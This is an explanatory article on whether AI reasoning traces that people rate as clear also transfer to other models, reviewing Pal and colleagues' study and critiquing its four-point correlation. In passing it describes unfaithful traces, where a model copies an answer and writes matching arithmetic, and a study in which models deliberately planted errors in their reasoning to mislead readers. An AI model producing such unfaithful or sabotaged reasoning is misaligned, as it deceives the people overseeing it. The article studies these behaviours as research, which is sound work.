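# Does reasoning that users find clear also transfer better to other AI models?

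## What are clarity ratings and transfer, and why might they go together?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Examples include OpenAI's recent GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Developers train models to do this because it raises accuracy on problems that take several steps, such as those in mathematics and programming. Researchers call the intermediate text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. It can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*.

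People read reasoning traces to see how a model got its answer. Other models can also take a trace as input and work from it as if it were their own. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) directly compares whether people find traces clear with whether those traces lead other models to the same answer. Most other research measures only clarity or only transfer.

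An invented example will help to keep the terms apart. It imitates a common type of test item, in which a model reads a patient's notes and computes a clinical value. Suppose the notes describe a 60-year-old woman who weighs 72 kg and has a serum creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL. The question asks for her creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast her kidneys filter her blood. A model might write:

> The question asks for creatinine clearance, so I will use the Cockcroft-Gault formula: (140 − age) × weight, divided by 72 × creatinine. The patient is 60, and 140 − 60 = 80. Her weight is 72 kg, so the top is 80 × 72 = 5,760. Her creatinine is 2.0, so the bottom is 72 × 2.0 = 144. Dividing gives 40. The patient is a woman, so I multiply by 0.85. The answer is 34 mL/min.

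### Four properties of a trace

A clarity rating is a person's score, usually from 1 to 5, for how clear or easy to follow a trace is. Pal and colleagues asked their raters whether the steps "were clear and well explained", whether the answer followed clearly from them, and how confident the raters felt that they had understood. All three questions measure a reader's impression, and the reader does not have to solve anything with the trace or find a mistake in it.

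Other researchers use the word legibility. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define it as whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score it from 0 to 4. Under this definition, confused reasoning that takes wrong approaches can still get full marks if a person could follow it.

Transfer is the effect of one model's trace on another model's answers. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the model that writes the trace the provider and the model that works from it the receiver. The experimenter puts the provider's trace where the receiver's own reasoning would normally go, then has the receiver answer the question. One score is consistency, which is how often different models give the same answer from the same trace, right or wrong. Another is transfer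 accuracy, which is how often receivers reach the correct answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) uses a finer measure called transfer utility, which tracks how well a weaker model answers as it is shown longer and longer opening parts of a trace.

A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that an explanation can have either one without the other. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. On this view, human judges measure plausibility even when asked about faithfulness. Clarity differs from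 plausibility, since a reader can follow an argument without believing it, but a clarity rating also measures how a trace seems to readers rather than whether it is faithful.

To assess faithfulness, researchers have to probe the model itself, for instance by checking whether its answer depends on the steps it wrote. The results vary considerably by model and task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared 16 models and found that fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary to the answer in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. For two DeepSeek-R1 models, the figure was 91–93% for school mathematics but only 36–40% for judging the sentiment of a text.

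The last property, correctness, is simply whether the final answer is right.

Small changes to the kidney example can make a trace do well on some of these properties and badly on others. Deleting the sentence about multiplying by 0.85 changes the answer to 40, which is wrong. The trace still reads as smoothly as before, and a rater who doesn't know the formula couldn't tell that a step is missing. Receivers would probably answer 40 too, unless one of them knew the formula and put the factor back. The trace would be clear and score high on consistency, but its transfer accuracy would be near zero.

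If the original were shortened to "CG: 80·72/144, F, ×.85", most people would give it a low clarity rating. A capable model could probably still finish the calculation and get 34, so the trace would transfer without being clear to a person.

Two models can write the same reasoning even if only one of them followed it. One might have computed 34 by the steps shown, while the other copied the number from a remark elsewhere in the notes and then wrote arithmetic to match. Raters and receivers see the same words, so clarity ratings and transfer scores can't distinguish the faithful trace from the unfaithful one. Cheng and colleagues openly accept this and treat traces as texts that may carry useful information whether or not they are faithful.

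### Why clarity and transfer might go together

The simplest argument for a link is that some defects should hinder any reader. If the kidney trace jumped from the patient's age straight to 40, both a person and a receiver would have to reconstruct the missing arithmetic. Roytburg and colleagues base transfer utility on this assumption. They reason that a trace skipping essential steps gives a weaker model less to build on.

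People object to such gaps. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how users diagnose errors in traces, one participant complained of steps that "make abrupt jumps" and connect poorly to what came before. Participants also struggled to link premises to conclusions when the reasoning contained self-corrections or branches.

Formal criteria for human readers also suggest that clarity and transfer might go together. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which presents a trillion-parameter model, compared how comprehensible traces are to a person by asking whether each step follows from the one before, whether the text gives the reason for each result, and whether it is free of invented facts and wrong intermediate values. Almost none of these criteria are specific to human readers. A wrong intermediate value, for example, is at least as harmful to a receiving model that accepts it without checking.

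Emmons and colleagues' second score, coverage, measures whether a trace contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output without working out any non-trivial step alone. This is even closer to transfer, and would be very nearly a definition of it if the reader were a model instead of a person. Clarity and transfer may also go together because language models learned to read from text that people wrote for one another, so an order of presentation that suits people may well suit models.

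### Why they might come apart

All of this assumes that raters notice when something is missing, which they may not. Emmons and colleagues tested their scoring method by deleting paragraphs or an important step from good traces. Coverage scores fell, but legibility scores for the remaining text often stayed high. The scorer was a model, and people might notice more. But they could easily miss an omission too, because prose can read smoothly without a necessary step, as the kidney trace does without its 0.85.

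Length is a second reason clarity and transfer might not go together. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* described traces as too long, repetitive and badly structured, but models may cope better with such traces. Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 models by how much their traces helped weaker ones. Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came first, third and fourth, with traces that averaged roughly 3,800 to 4,800 tokens and were full of repetition and backtracking. Google's Gemma-3-12B, which averaged 686 tokens, came seventh. Nobody asked people to rate these traces, though it is reasonable to infer that they would dislike the long ones. However, Roytburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which verbosity made weak models worse at overseeing strong ones.

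A receiver can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the quality or clarity of the reasoning. The kidney trace ends with "34 mL/min", and a receiver could copy that number without using the reasoning above it. Researchers use the term "answer leakage" when the final answer appears in the trace. Cheng and colleagues found that leakage explained most of the transfer on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, when receivers had to answer immediately. On multiple-choice questions that test knowledge, the receiver's own competence played a larger part. Pal and colleagues tried to limit leakage by having another model strip explicit answers from the traces before passing them on.

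Human raters may reward style. People can mistake the feeling of ease in reading something, which psychologists call processing fluency, for understanding or truth. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 participants judged reasoning laid out in different formats, and simpler chains of thought helped them find errors better than the format they preferred. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) draws on several such results to recommend that researchers evaluate readability, preference, correctness and well-calibrated trust separately.

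The case for a link between clarity and transfer therefore looks strongest for traces with visible gaps or steps in a confusing order, and much weaker for traces that contain the same steps but differ in length, polish or notation.

### What a link would be good for

Studies with human raters are slow, and for specialised material they need raters who know the subject. A transfer test needs only some models and a set of questions, and the questions don't need known answers if the test scores consistency. If transfer predicted what people find clear, developers could use it instead of many human studies. Pal and colleagues present their method as the kind of automated, quantitative test that research on explanations has lacked, and they think it has some bearing on whether explanations work for people. They add that this assumption may fail if models share a bias towards a particular explanation.

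People could also make the reverse inference, using the clarity of AI reasoning to judge its quality. This would be useful because they increasingly meet AI reasoning on problems they could not solve themselves. It would require much more than the first use does. Clarity would have to correlate with transfer accuracy on problems where the rater cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A link between clarity and consistency would not be enough, because receivers can agree on 40 when the answer is 34.

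Mistaking a plausible explanation for a model's real reasoning could do serious harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be how the model reached it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about current language models, whose persuasive explanations can hide a reliance on spurious correlations or unsupported evidence.

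### Raw traces and the summaries users see

One practical complication is that the leading companies mostly do not show users their models' traces. Anthropic says in *Thinking*, its developer documentation, that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models omit even that unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and offers summaries on request. Google says in *Gemini thinking* that developers receive only summaries of Gemini's full thoughts, and only if they switch them on. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how applications can return the full trace from its open-weight models.

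Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, test raw traces and summaries separately for this reason, along with explanations that a model writes afterwards to justify an answer. Someone who finds Claude's reasoning clear is partly rating the prose of the model that wrote the summary. That summary may leave out repetition that tires people, and with it some of the detail that a weaker model could have used. An experimenter could test transfer by giving the summary to a receiving model, but the result might not hold for the trace behind it.

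For these reasons, Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison and studied only open models. Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, were able to score Gemini's internal traces, which Google's customers never see.

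## What did the study that measured both find?

Pal and colleagues start from the common view that a good explanation leads a new reader to the conclusion its author intended. They first use other models as the readers and measure how often a shared reasoning trace leads those models to the same answer. They then ask people to rate some of the traces. The model experiments cover five models, 200 questions and eleven ways of producing a trace. The user study is much smaller, with 15 people, 10 questions and four sources of traces.

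### Models and questions

The five models are all open-weight and date from 2025. They are Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning (1.5 billion parameters), OpenThinker (7 billion), OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion), Alibaba's QwQ (32 billion) and DAPO (32 billion), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. GPT-OSS can reason at low, medium or high effort. Pal and colleagues ran it at low effort because it did best on the medical questions at that setting.

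Half of the questions come from MedCalc-Bench, a collection of medical calculations much like the kidney example. Pal and colleagues drew 100 at random and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference value exactly.

The other half come from Instruction Induction, a test of general reasoning. A model is given five inputs with their outputs and has to write the instruction that turns the inputs into the outputs. In one task, the inputs are lists of words, and the hidden instruction is to find the word with the most vowels and return its number of consonants. Pal and colleagues took 8 tasks from the original benchmark, wrote 12 harder ones, and used five questions from each. Correct instructions can be worded differently, so the researchers scored answers with BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning and can give partial credit.

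### Four conditions

In every condition, a model answers a question after receiving text where its own reasoning would go, and only that text differs between conditions.

- In the empty condition there is no text, so the model answers straight away.
- In the default condition the model works from its own trace. Pal and colleagues made one version with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and another with sampling, in which it picks at random among the likelier tokens.
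- In the transfer condition the model works from a trace that another model wrote with greedy decoding.
- In the ensemble condition it works from a trace that several models built together, one sentence at a time.

Pal and colleagues proposed the ensemble to produce traces less tied to the quirks of any one model. Two generator models propose short candidates for the next sentence, of at most 15 tokens each, and a third model, the evaluator, keeps the candidate with the lowest perplexity. The generators then continue from the lengthened text until one signals that the reasoning is finished or the trace reaches its maximum length.

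Perplexity measures how surprising a piece of text is to a model. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it. For a sentence of m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m)

Suppose the evaluator gives a candidate's three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If each token in another candidate has a probability of 0.5, that candidate's perplexity is 2 and the evaluator keeps it instead. This step doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so the evaluator could keep a common but wrong formula over a correct one to which it gives a low probability.

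Pal and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to remove stated answers from the traces. They told it to delete any sentence that directly states the final answer, keep every hint word for word and add nothing. In the kidney trace, o4-mini would presumably delete "The answer is 34 mL/min" but leave the step that multiplies 40 by 0.85. The receiver would then only have to do one multiplication.

Removing the stated answers from the traces made little difference on average. With GPT-OSS's traces, the five models' average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench fell from 41% to 39%, but the accuracy of Nemotron, the smallest model, fell from 39% to 26%. The results below are for traces without stated answers, unless noted otherwise.

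### How consistency differs from accuracy

Pal and colleagues write their formula for consistency as a sum of matches between models' answers, but they report averages over pairs of models, which comes to

consistency = pairs of models that give the same answer ÷ all pairs of models

Suppose five models are given the same trace and answer 20, 20, 20, 25 and 31, and the correct answer is 25. The three models that answered 20 form three matching pairs out of a possible 10, so consistency is 30%. Only one of the five models is correct, so accuracy is 20%. If all five models answered 20, consistency would rise to 100% and accuracy would fall to zero.

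Consistency rises quickly as a majority grows. It is 30% when three of the five models agree and the other two each give a different answer, and 60% when four agree.

### Shared traces brought the models together

On MedCalc-Bench, consistency rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% when the models worked from a shared trace. This is roughly the difference between three of the five models agreeing on a typical question and slightly more than four agreeing. Pal and colleagues also found that each model agreed with itself between 20% and about 50% of the time. Different models reading one trace could therefore agree with each other more often than a single model agreed with itself.

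Some of this agreement came from the model that wrote the trace. Pairs that included that model tended to agree more than pairs in which neither model had written the trace.

The effect was much smaller on Instruction Induction, where the ensemble raised consistency from 54% to 62%. These figures are harder to interpret because BERTScore gives partial credit to instructions that are only somewhat alike. Average accuracy on this benchmark also varied little, from 55% without reasoning to 61% with the best traces.

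The sources rank differently on the two benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, ensembles with GPT-OSS as the evaluator were clearly the most consistent. With GPT-OSS as a generator instead, consistency was towards the bottom of the range, though still higher than for GPT-OSS's own traces. On Instruction Induction, GPT-OSS's traces transferred better than any other single model's, and the ensemble that used it as a generator did better than the other ensembles. How well a trace transfers seems to depend on the task as well as on the model that wrote it.

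A shared trace could raise or lower accuracy, depending on which model produced it. The table gives the percentage of MedCalc-Bench questions that each model answered correctly.

| Trace given to the model | Nemotron | OpenThinker | GPT-OSS | QwQ | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| The model's own (greedy) | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 |
| Nemotron's | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
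| OpenThinker's | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS's | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ's | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO's | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| Ensemble: QwQ and DAPO write, GPT-OSS picks | 39 | 37 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Ensemble: QwQ and GPT-OSS write, DAPO picks | 28 | 37 | 45 | 42 | 43 |

The two smallest models gained most from other models' reasoning traces. OpenThinker got 24% right with its own traces and 44% with GPT-OSS's. Other traces lowered accuracy: GPT-OSS got 45% right with no reasoning, but 24% with Nemotron's traces. Averaged over all five models, accuracy was 23% with Nemotron's traces and 24% with OpenThinker's, compared with 29% with no trace.

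### Agreement on wrong answers

Pal and colleagues emphasize that part of the rise in consistency came from models converging on the same mistake. Their accuracy figures put a lower limit on these shared errors. No kind of trace raised average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench above 41%, even with the answers left in, so shared right answers can account for at most 41 of the 66 percentage points of agreement. The remaining 25 points or more, over a third of all agreement, must be shared wrong answers. Exact matching is strict, so a few of these errors may only be rounding differences.

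Shared errors lower accuracy, but they are good evidence that traces influence the models that read them. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) explain in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* that two models that are both right may have known the answer independently, but a model that reads another's trace is unlikely to reproduce its particular wrong answer by chance.

Errors in the benchmark do not seem to explain the pattern. After Pal and colleagues finished their main analysis, the creators of MedCalc-Bench released a version with corrected reference answers. Pal and colleagues repeated their evaluation on the questions the two versions share, and the trends in consistency stayed much the same.

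### Reinforcement learning raised consistency more reliably than accuracy

Pal and colleagues next asked whether training a model to give better answers also makes its traces transfer better. They trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. The researchers then gave the traces from before and after training to the same five receivers.

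The first model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Training raised its own accuracy from 0.11 to 0.18. Receivers given its traces also reached the same answer much more often, with consistency rising from 0.11 to 0.39, but their accuracy stayed flat, at 0.30 before training and 0.29 after.

Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved on every measure. Its own accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.45, receivers' accuracy from 0.25 to 0.44, and their consistency from 0.25 to 0.46. Two models are too few to say which outcome is more typical, but the DeepSeek result shows that a developer who tracked only consistency could see a large improvement while receivers became no more accurate.

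Pal and colleagues suggest that future training could reward consistency and transfer accuracy directly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents a method that rewards transfer accuracy. During training, it cuts off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gives the fragment to a receiver. The model earns an extra reward only if the receiver then reaches the correct answer.

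### The user study

The 15 participants, all computer science or healthcare researchers, answered an anonymous online survey. Pal and colleagues took 10 problems from MedCalc-Bench and produced four traces for each. Two were the ordinary traces of GPT-OSS and DAPO, and the other two came from ensembles. In one ensemble, QwQ and DAPO wrote candidate sentences and GPT-OSS picked among them. In the other, QwQ and GPT-OSS wrote the candidates and DAPO picked. Each participant saw five randomly selected examples, balanced across the conditions.

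The survey had three items with answers from 1 to 5, followed by a ranking:

- Clarity of steps: "The reasoning steps were clear and well explained", from "very unclear" to "very clear".
- Ease of following: "The answer follows clearly from the reasoning steps", from "very difficult" to "very confident".
- Confidence: "After reading, I feel confident I understood the reasoning", from "not confident at all" to "very confident".
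- Best overall: a ranking of the four traces "from most understandable to least understandable".

The second item is a little muddled. Its name refers to ease, but its statement is about whether the conclusion follows, and the label for its top score seems to belong to the third item. A participant could reasonably have read it as a question about logic or about effort.

Pal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that participants rated the traces without using them. They explain that the medical problems required expertise that participants often lacked.

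The next table gives the average gap between each pair of sources, with the better-liked source named first. A gap of 1.00 is one point on the five-point scale, except in the last column, where it is one place in the ranking.

| Comparison | Clarity | Ease | Confidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble picked by GPT-OSS, over GPT-OSS | 1.58 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| Ensemble picked by GPT-OSS, over ensemble picked by DAPO | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
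| DAPO, over GPT-OSS | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| DAPO, over ensemble picked by DAPO | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Ensemble picked by GPT-OSS, over DAPO | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Ensemble picked by DAPO, over GPT-OSS | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

All four measures put the sources in the same order. The ensemble picked by GPT-OSS came first, DAPO second, the ensemble picked by DAPO third, and GPT-OSS last. The gaps between the top two and the bottom two are large, and the gaps within each pair are much smaller.

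The smaller gaps are less certain. In their main text, Pal and colleagues use t-tests and find a significant difference between DAPO and the top ensemble only on the overall ranking, not on clarity, ease or confidence. In an appendix, they use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and mark all of those differences as significant. The large gaps are significant on both tests.

Pal and colleagues then compared the ratings with each source's consistency and accuracy among the models. Both correlated positively with the ratings, and consistency correlated more strongly. The researchers conclude that people also give higher ratings to traces that generalize to other models, but they caution that the result rests on only four combinations of models.

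The GPT-OSS results help explain why accuracy predicted so little. Receivers answered 39% of questions correctly from GPT-OSS's traces and 38% from DAPO's, yet people rated GPT-OSS's traces about a point lower. Average accuracy differed by only about two percentage points across all four sources, so it could hardly explain rating gaps of more than a point. Consistency, however, was high for the ensemble that people liked best and low for the two sources they liked least.

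The ratings also divide by which model wrote the text. DAPO wrote all or part of both better-liked sources, and GPT-OSS wrote all or part of both less-liked ones. Picking the least surprising sentence can't have been enough to please readers, since the evaluators did this in both ensembles and only one of them rated well. Participants may have disliked the way GPT-OSS writes, especially at its low effort setting. If so, the correlation would not mean much unless the same writing also made receivers disagree, which the study didn't test.

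Pal and colleagues state the conclusion more strongly on their project page. They call consistency a better predictor of human preference than accuracy, without mentioning the small number of sources. They also suggest that people find generalizable explanations more understandable and more "convincing". The survey doesn't support "convincing", because it asked participants whether they were confident that they had understood the reasoning, not whether they believed it.

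### Related studies since and before

No one appears to have published a replication of the user study or a larger study that collects both clarity ratings and transfer scores for the same traces. Other researchers have tested transfer much more thoroughly.

Roytburg and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues' work and say that it did not compare transfer across large reasoning models. Their own study, which uses 84,396 traces from 12 models, found a mild negative correlation (−0.39) between a model's own accuracy and how useful its traces were to weaker models. This seems to contradict Pal and colleagues' finding, described above, that traces from weak models made stronger models do worse. The difference is probably because Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all of their reasoning models had solved, so their weaker models could not pass on wrong answers.

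Two models, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, appear in both studies. Roytburg and colleagues ranked QwQ fourth for transfer utility and GPT-OSS ninth, using receivers of 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. Pal and colleagues' smallest receiver, Nemotron, fits this order, getting 34% right with QwQ's traces and 26% with GPT-OSS's. OpenThinker, which is larger, did better with GPT-OSS's traces (44%) than with QwQ's (37%). With only 100 questions, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance, but they leave open the possibility that very weak models need a different kind of trace from stronger ones.

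The study by Aggarwal and colleagues is the closest large-scale counterpart to the consistency results. They paired four models that write traces with seven that read them, and counted how often the reader reached the writer's answer, whether right or wrong. The rates were 96.6% and 96.0% on two sets of arithmetic problems, 81.9% on science questions and 80.5% on common-sense questions. These are well above the 66% on MedCalc-Bench, but the measures differ (Pal and colleagues also compare readers with one another) and school arithmetic is much easier than clinical calculation. One very poor reader, Mistral-7B, also lowered the science and common-sense averages. It matched the writer on only 42% of the science questions and 33% of the common-sense ones, while five of the other six readers did so on about 90%.

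Aggarwal and colleagues had each writer model plant a serious error in its own reasoning while keeping the length and tone, and two human annotators judged whether the result was still coherent. A trace passed if it was a recognizable attempt at the question, even if its arithmetic was wrong. This is a far lower standard than clarity, and the annotators judged only the sabotaged traces, so their ratings can't show whether clearer traces transferred better. The sabotaged traces made reader models abandon between 28% and 49% of the answers they had previously got right, depending on the benchmark.

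Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested transfer differently, by asking a judge model, GPT-5-mini, to predict how a smaller model would answer a new question about a passage. The judge made predictions with and without the smaller model's reasoning on an earlier question about the same passage. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved the judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 percentage points, and its predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that any model could use, and a smaller part from something particular to Llama. This supports Pal and colleagues' view that traces contain more than the quirks of the models that produced them. Hong and Roth used no human raters, and they say it remains an open question how closely a model's predictions in such a test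 match human understanding.

Researchers distinguished between model readers and human readers before any of these studies. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes how to train a strong model to write solutions that a smaller model can check. Its authors mainly studied legibility to smaller models, but wrote that they ultimately cared about legibility to humans, which needed more systematic study.

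*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) comes closer to measuring effects on both people and models, though it studies persuasion instead of clarity. People and language models rated how plausible the answer was in each of 200 common-sense question-and-answer pairs. Some raters also saw AI-written arguments for the answer, against it, or both. Across 3,000 human and 13,600 model ratings, the arguments changed both groups' ratings, but the models were more sensitive to them and the two groups did not always react alike.

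That design has an advantage over Pal and colleagues' user study because people and models did the same task. Pal and colleagues asked models for answers but asked people only for their impressions. Their participants never had to work out a clinical value from a trace, so nobody knows whether the traces that led models to the same answer would also have led people to it.

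## How strong is the correlation it reports?

The correlation between ratings and consistency is based on four data points, one for each source of traces. Each point pairs the average rating that people gave a source with how often models agreed after reading its traces. Because there are only four points, Pal and colleagues advise caution. They also fit straight lines to these points on their project page.

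### What four points can show

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely points follow a straight line. For paired values x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. High values easily occur by chance when there are few data points. For instance, any two points lie exactly on a line.

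With only four points, every value of r between −1 and 1 is equally likely if x and y are unrelated and normally distributed. The two-sided p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong in either direction when no real relationship exists, is therefore 1 − |r|. For example, one in five sets of four unrelated points would give a correlation of 0.8 or stronger. For p to fall below the conventional 0.05, |r| must exceed 0.95, which matches the threshold in the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*. With 30 points, the threshold is only 0.361.

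Pal and colleagues give no coefficient in the text for the correlation with consistency. If r were 0.9, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval, which is crude for so few points, would run from about −0.45 to almost 1. The data would therefore be compatible with a very close relationship, none at all, or a moderate one in the opposite direction.

Comparing ranks doesn't require assuming normality, but it doesn't help much. Four sources can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. One matches the order of the ratings exactly and one exactly reverses it, so even perfect agreement has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* counts the orders the same way for five pairs. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* lists one-sided levels, which count correlations in only one direction.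 The entry for four pairs is blank at 0.025, the equivalent of a two-sided 0.05, because no result could reach that level.

The agreement may have been perfect. Pal and colleagues describe how three of the sources (the two ensembles and GPT-OSS) ranked by consistency, and that order matches the order of their ratings.

These calculations also treat the four sources as independent. They are not, because DAPO and GPT-OSS each contributed to three of them, as writer or picker. If whatever people liked or disliked about a model carried over to each source it contributed to, the four sources amount to fewer than four separate observations.

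Clarity, ease, confidence and overall ranking all put the survey's sources in the same order, but these results aren't four independent tests, because the same people made all four judgments about the same traces. Calculated from the published gaps, the averages for ease, confidence and overall ranking each correlate with those for clarity at 0.99 or above, so the four items measure nearly the same thing. The mismatched scale labels on the ease item therefore don't seem to have changed the order of the sources. The high correlations also suggest that participants formed one general impression of each trace and repeated it for every item.

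Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) faced the same limit in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, where they compared automatic scores with human ratings for three translation systems. They found a perfect rank correlation for Fongbe and 0.5 for Hausa. With three systems, 0.5 means only that two systems swapped places. The researchers therefore treat these values as signs of whether the rankings agree, not as evidence of a strong statistical relationship.

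Recruiting more raters would not solve this problem. With 1,500 raters instead of 15, the average rating of each source would be much more precise, but there would still be only four sources.

### Averages and individual traces

Someone reading AI reasoning sees one trace at a time and wants to know whether a clearer trace is also one that other models would agree on. A correlation between the averages of whole sources doesn't show this, and assuming that it does is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

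Researchers who check automatic scores against human judgment distinguish two calculations for this reason. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), which tests models on filling gaps in stories, defines both. Suppose several models each produce an output for each of n items, and every output has a human score X and an automatic score Y. Then

system-level correlation = C(X̄, Ȳ)

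sample-level correlation = (1/n) × Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

where C is a correlation function such as Pearson's. The system-level version averages each model's scores over all the items and then correlates the averages. The sample-level version correlates the scores separately within each item i and then averages the n results. Pal and colleagues' correlation is a system-level one.

The two can point in opposite directions. In this invented example, four sources each write a trace for each of three questions. For simplicity, people give each source the same clarity rating on every question.

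| Source | Clarity rating | Consistency, question 1 | Consistency, question 2 | Consistency, question 3 | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 27% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 4 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| D | 5 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 40% |

The system-level correlation between average clarity and average consistency is 0.98, which is statistically significant even with four points. But on questions 1 and 2 the clearest trace is the least consistent, and the correlation is −1. Question 3 is the only one where clearer traces are more consistent, and the margin is wide enough to determine the averages. The sample-level correlation is −0.33.

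Real data are rarely this extreme, but the two levels often differ. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic scores for AI-written text, describes studies in which the scores matched human judgment better across systems than across single sentences. *References Matter* (2025) found little or no correlation between automatic scores and human ratings for individual summaries. Correlations between system averages were generally higher in the one of its two collections that had enough systems to calculate them. All these scores measure something other than agreement between models, so we can't use them to estimate how large the difference would be for reasoning traces.

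Pal and colleagues could have partly tested this with their 40 traces, four for each of ten questions, by using the same five models to compute a consistency score for each trace. The ratings would be noisy, because each trace would have only seven or eight raters on average, but 40 noisy points for individual traces would be more informative than four precise averages.

### Does consistency predict ratings better than accuracy?

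Accuracy differed by at most seven correct answers out of 500 between the four sources, which is a further problem for the claim that consistency is the better predictor. Receivers given traces with the stated answers removed gave 191 correct answers with DAPO's traces, 195 with the ensemble picked by DAPO, 197 with GPT-OSS's traces and 198 with the ensemble picked by GPT-OSS.

Statisticians call this restricted range. A quantity that barely varies can't account for much variation in anything else, however important it is in general. Even if every 10 percentage points of accuracy added a full point to a trace's clarity rating, accuracy would move the ratings by at most 0.14 points, because the sources differ in accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The actual ratings differ by up to 1.58 points, so other influences would hide the effect.

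The figures vary so little that even rounding can affect the correlation. Pal and colleagues report an average accuracy of 38% for the ensemble picked by DAPO, but the five models' figures average 39%. The next table shows the correlation between accuracy and clarity across the four sources, calculated from the published gaps in clarity and four versions of the accuracy figures.

| Accuracy figures | Correlation with clarity |
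|---|---|
| Stated answers removed, averages as printed | 0.41 |
| Stated answers removed, averages recalculated | −0.10 |
| Stated answers left in, averages as printed | −0.29 |
| Stated answers left in, averages recalculated | −0.64 |

Pal and colleagues report a positive correlation with accuracy, so their graph probably uses the printed averages for traces without stated answers, though its caption doesn't specify. None of the four values is close to significant, and a correlation whose sign depends on the second decimal place is not useful evidence about whether people prefer traces that lead models to right answers.

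A fair comparison would need sources that differ both in how clear users find their reasoning and in how well it transfers. Pal and colleagues could have included Nemotron and OpenThinker, whose traces led to much worse results for receivers, but they left both out of the survey. Adjovi and colleagues had a similar difficulty with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that Pal and colleagues also used for their general reasoning task. BERTScore gave almost identical scores, between 0.876 and 0.878, to the three Hausa systems that people had rated. Adjovi and colleagues concluded that it was of limited use for telling translations apart.

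### The 375 pairs

The evidence for the differences in ratings is better than the evidence for the correlation, but weaker than some of the published p-values imply.

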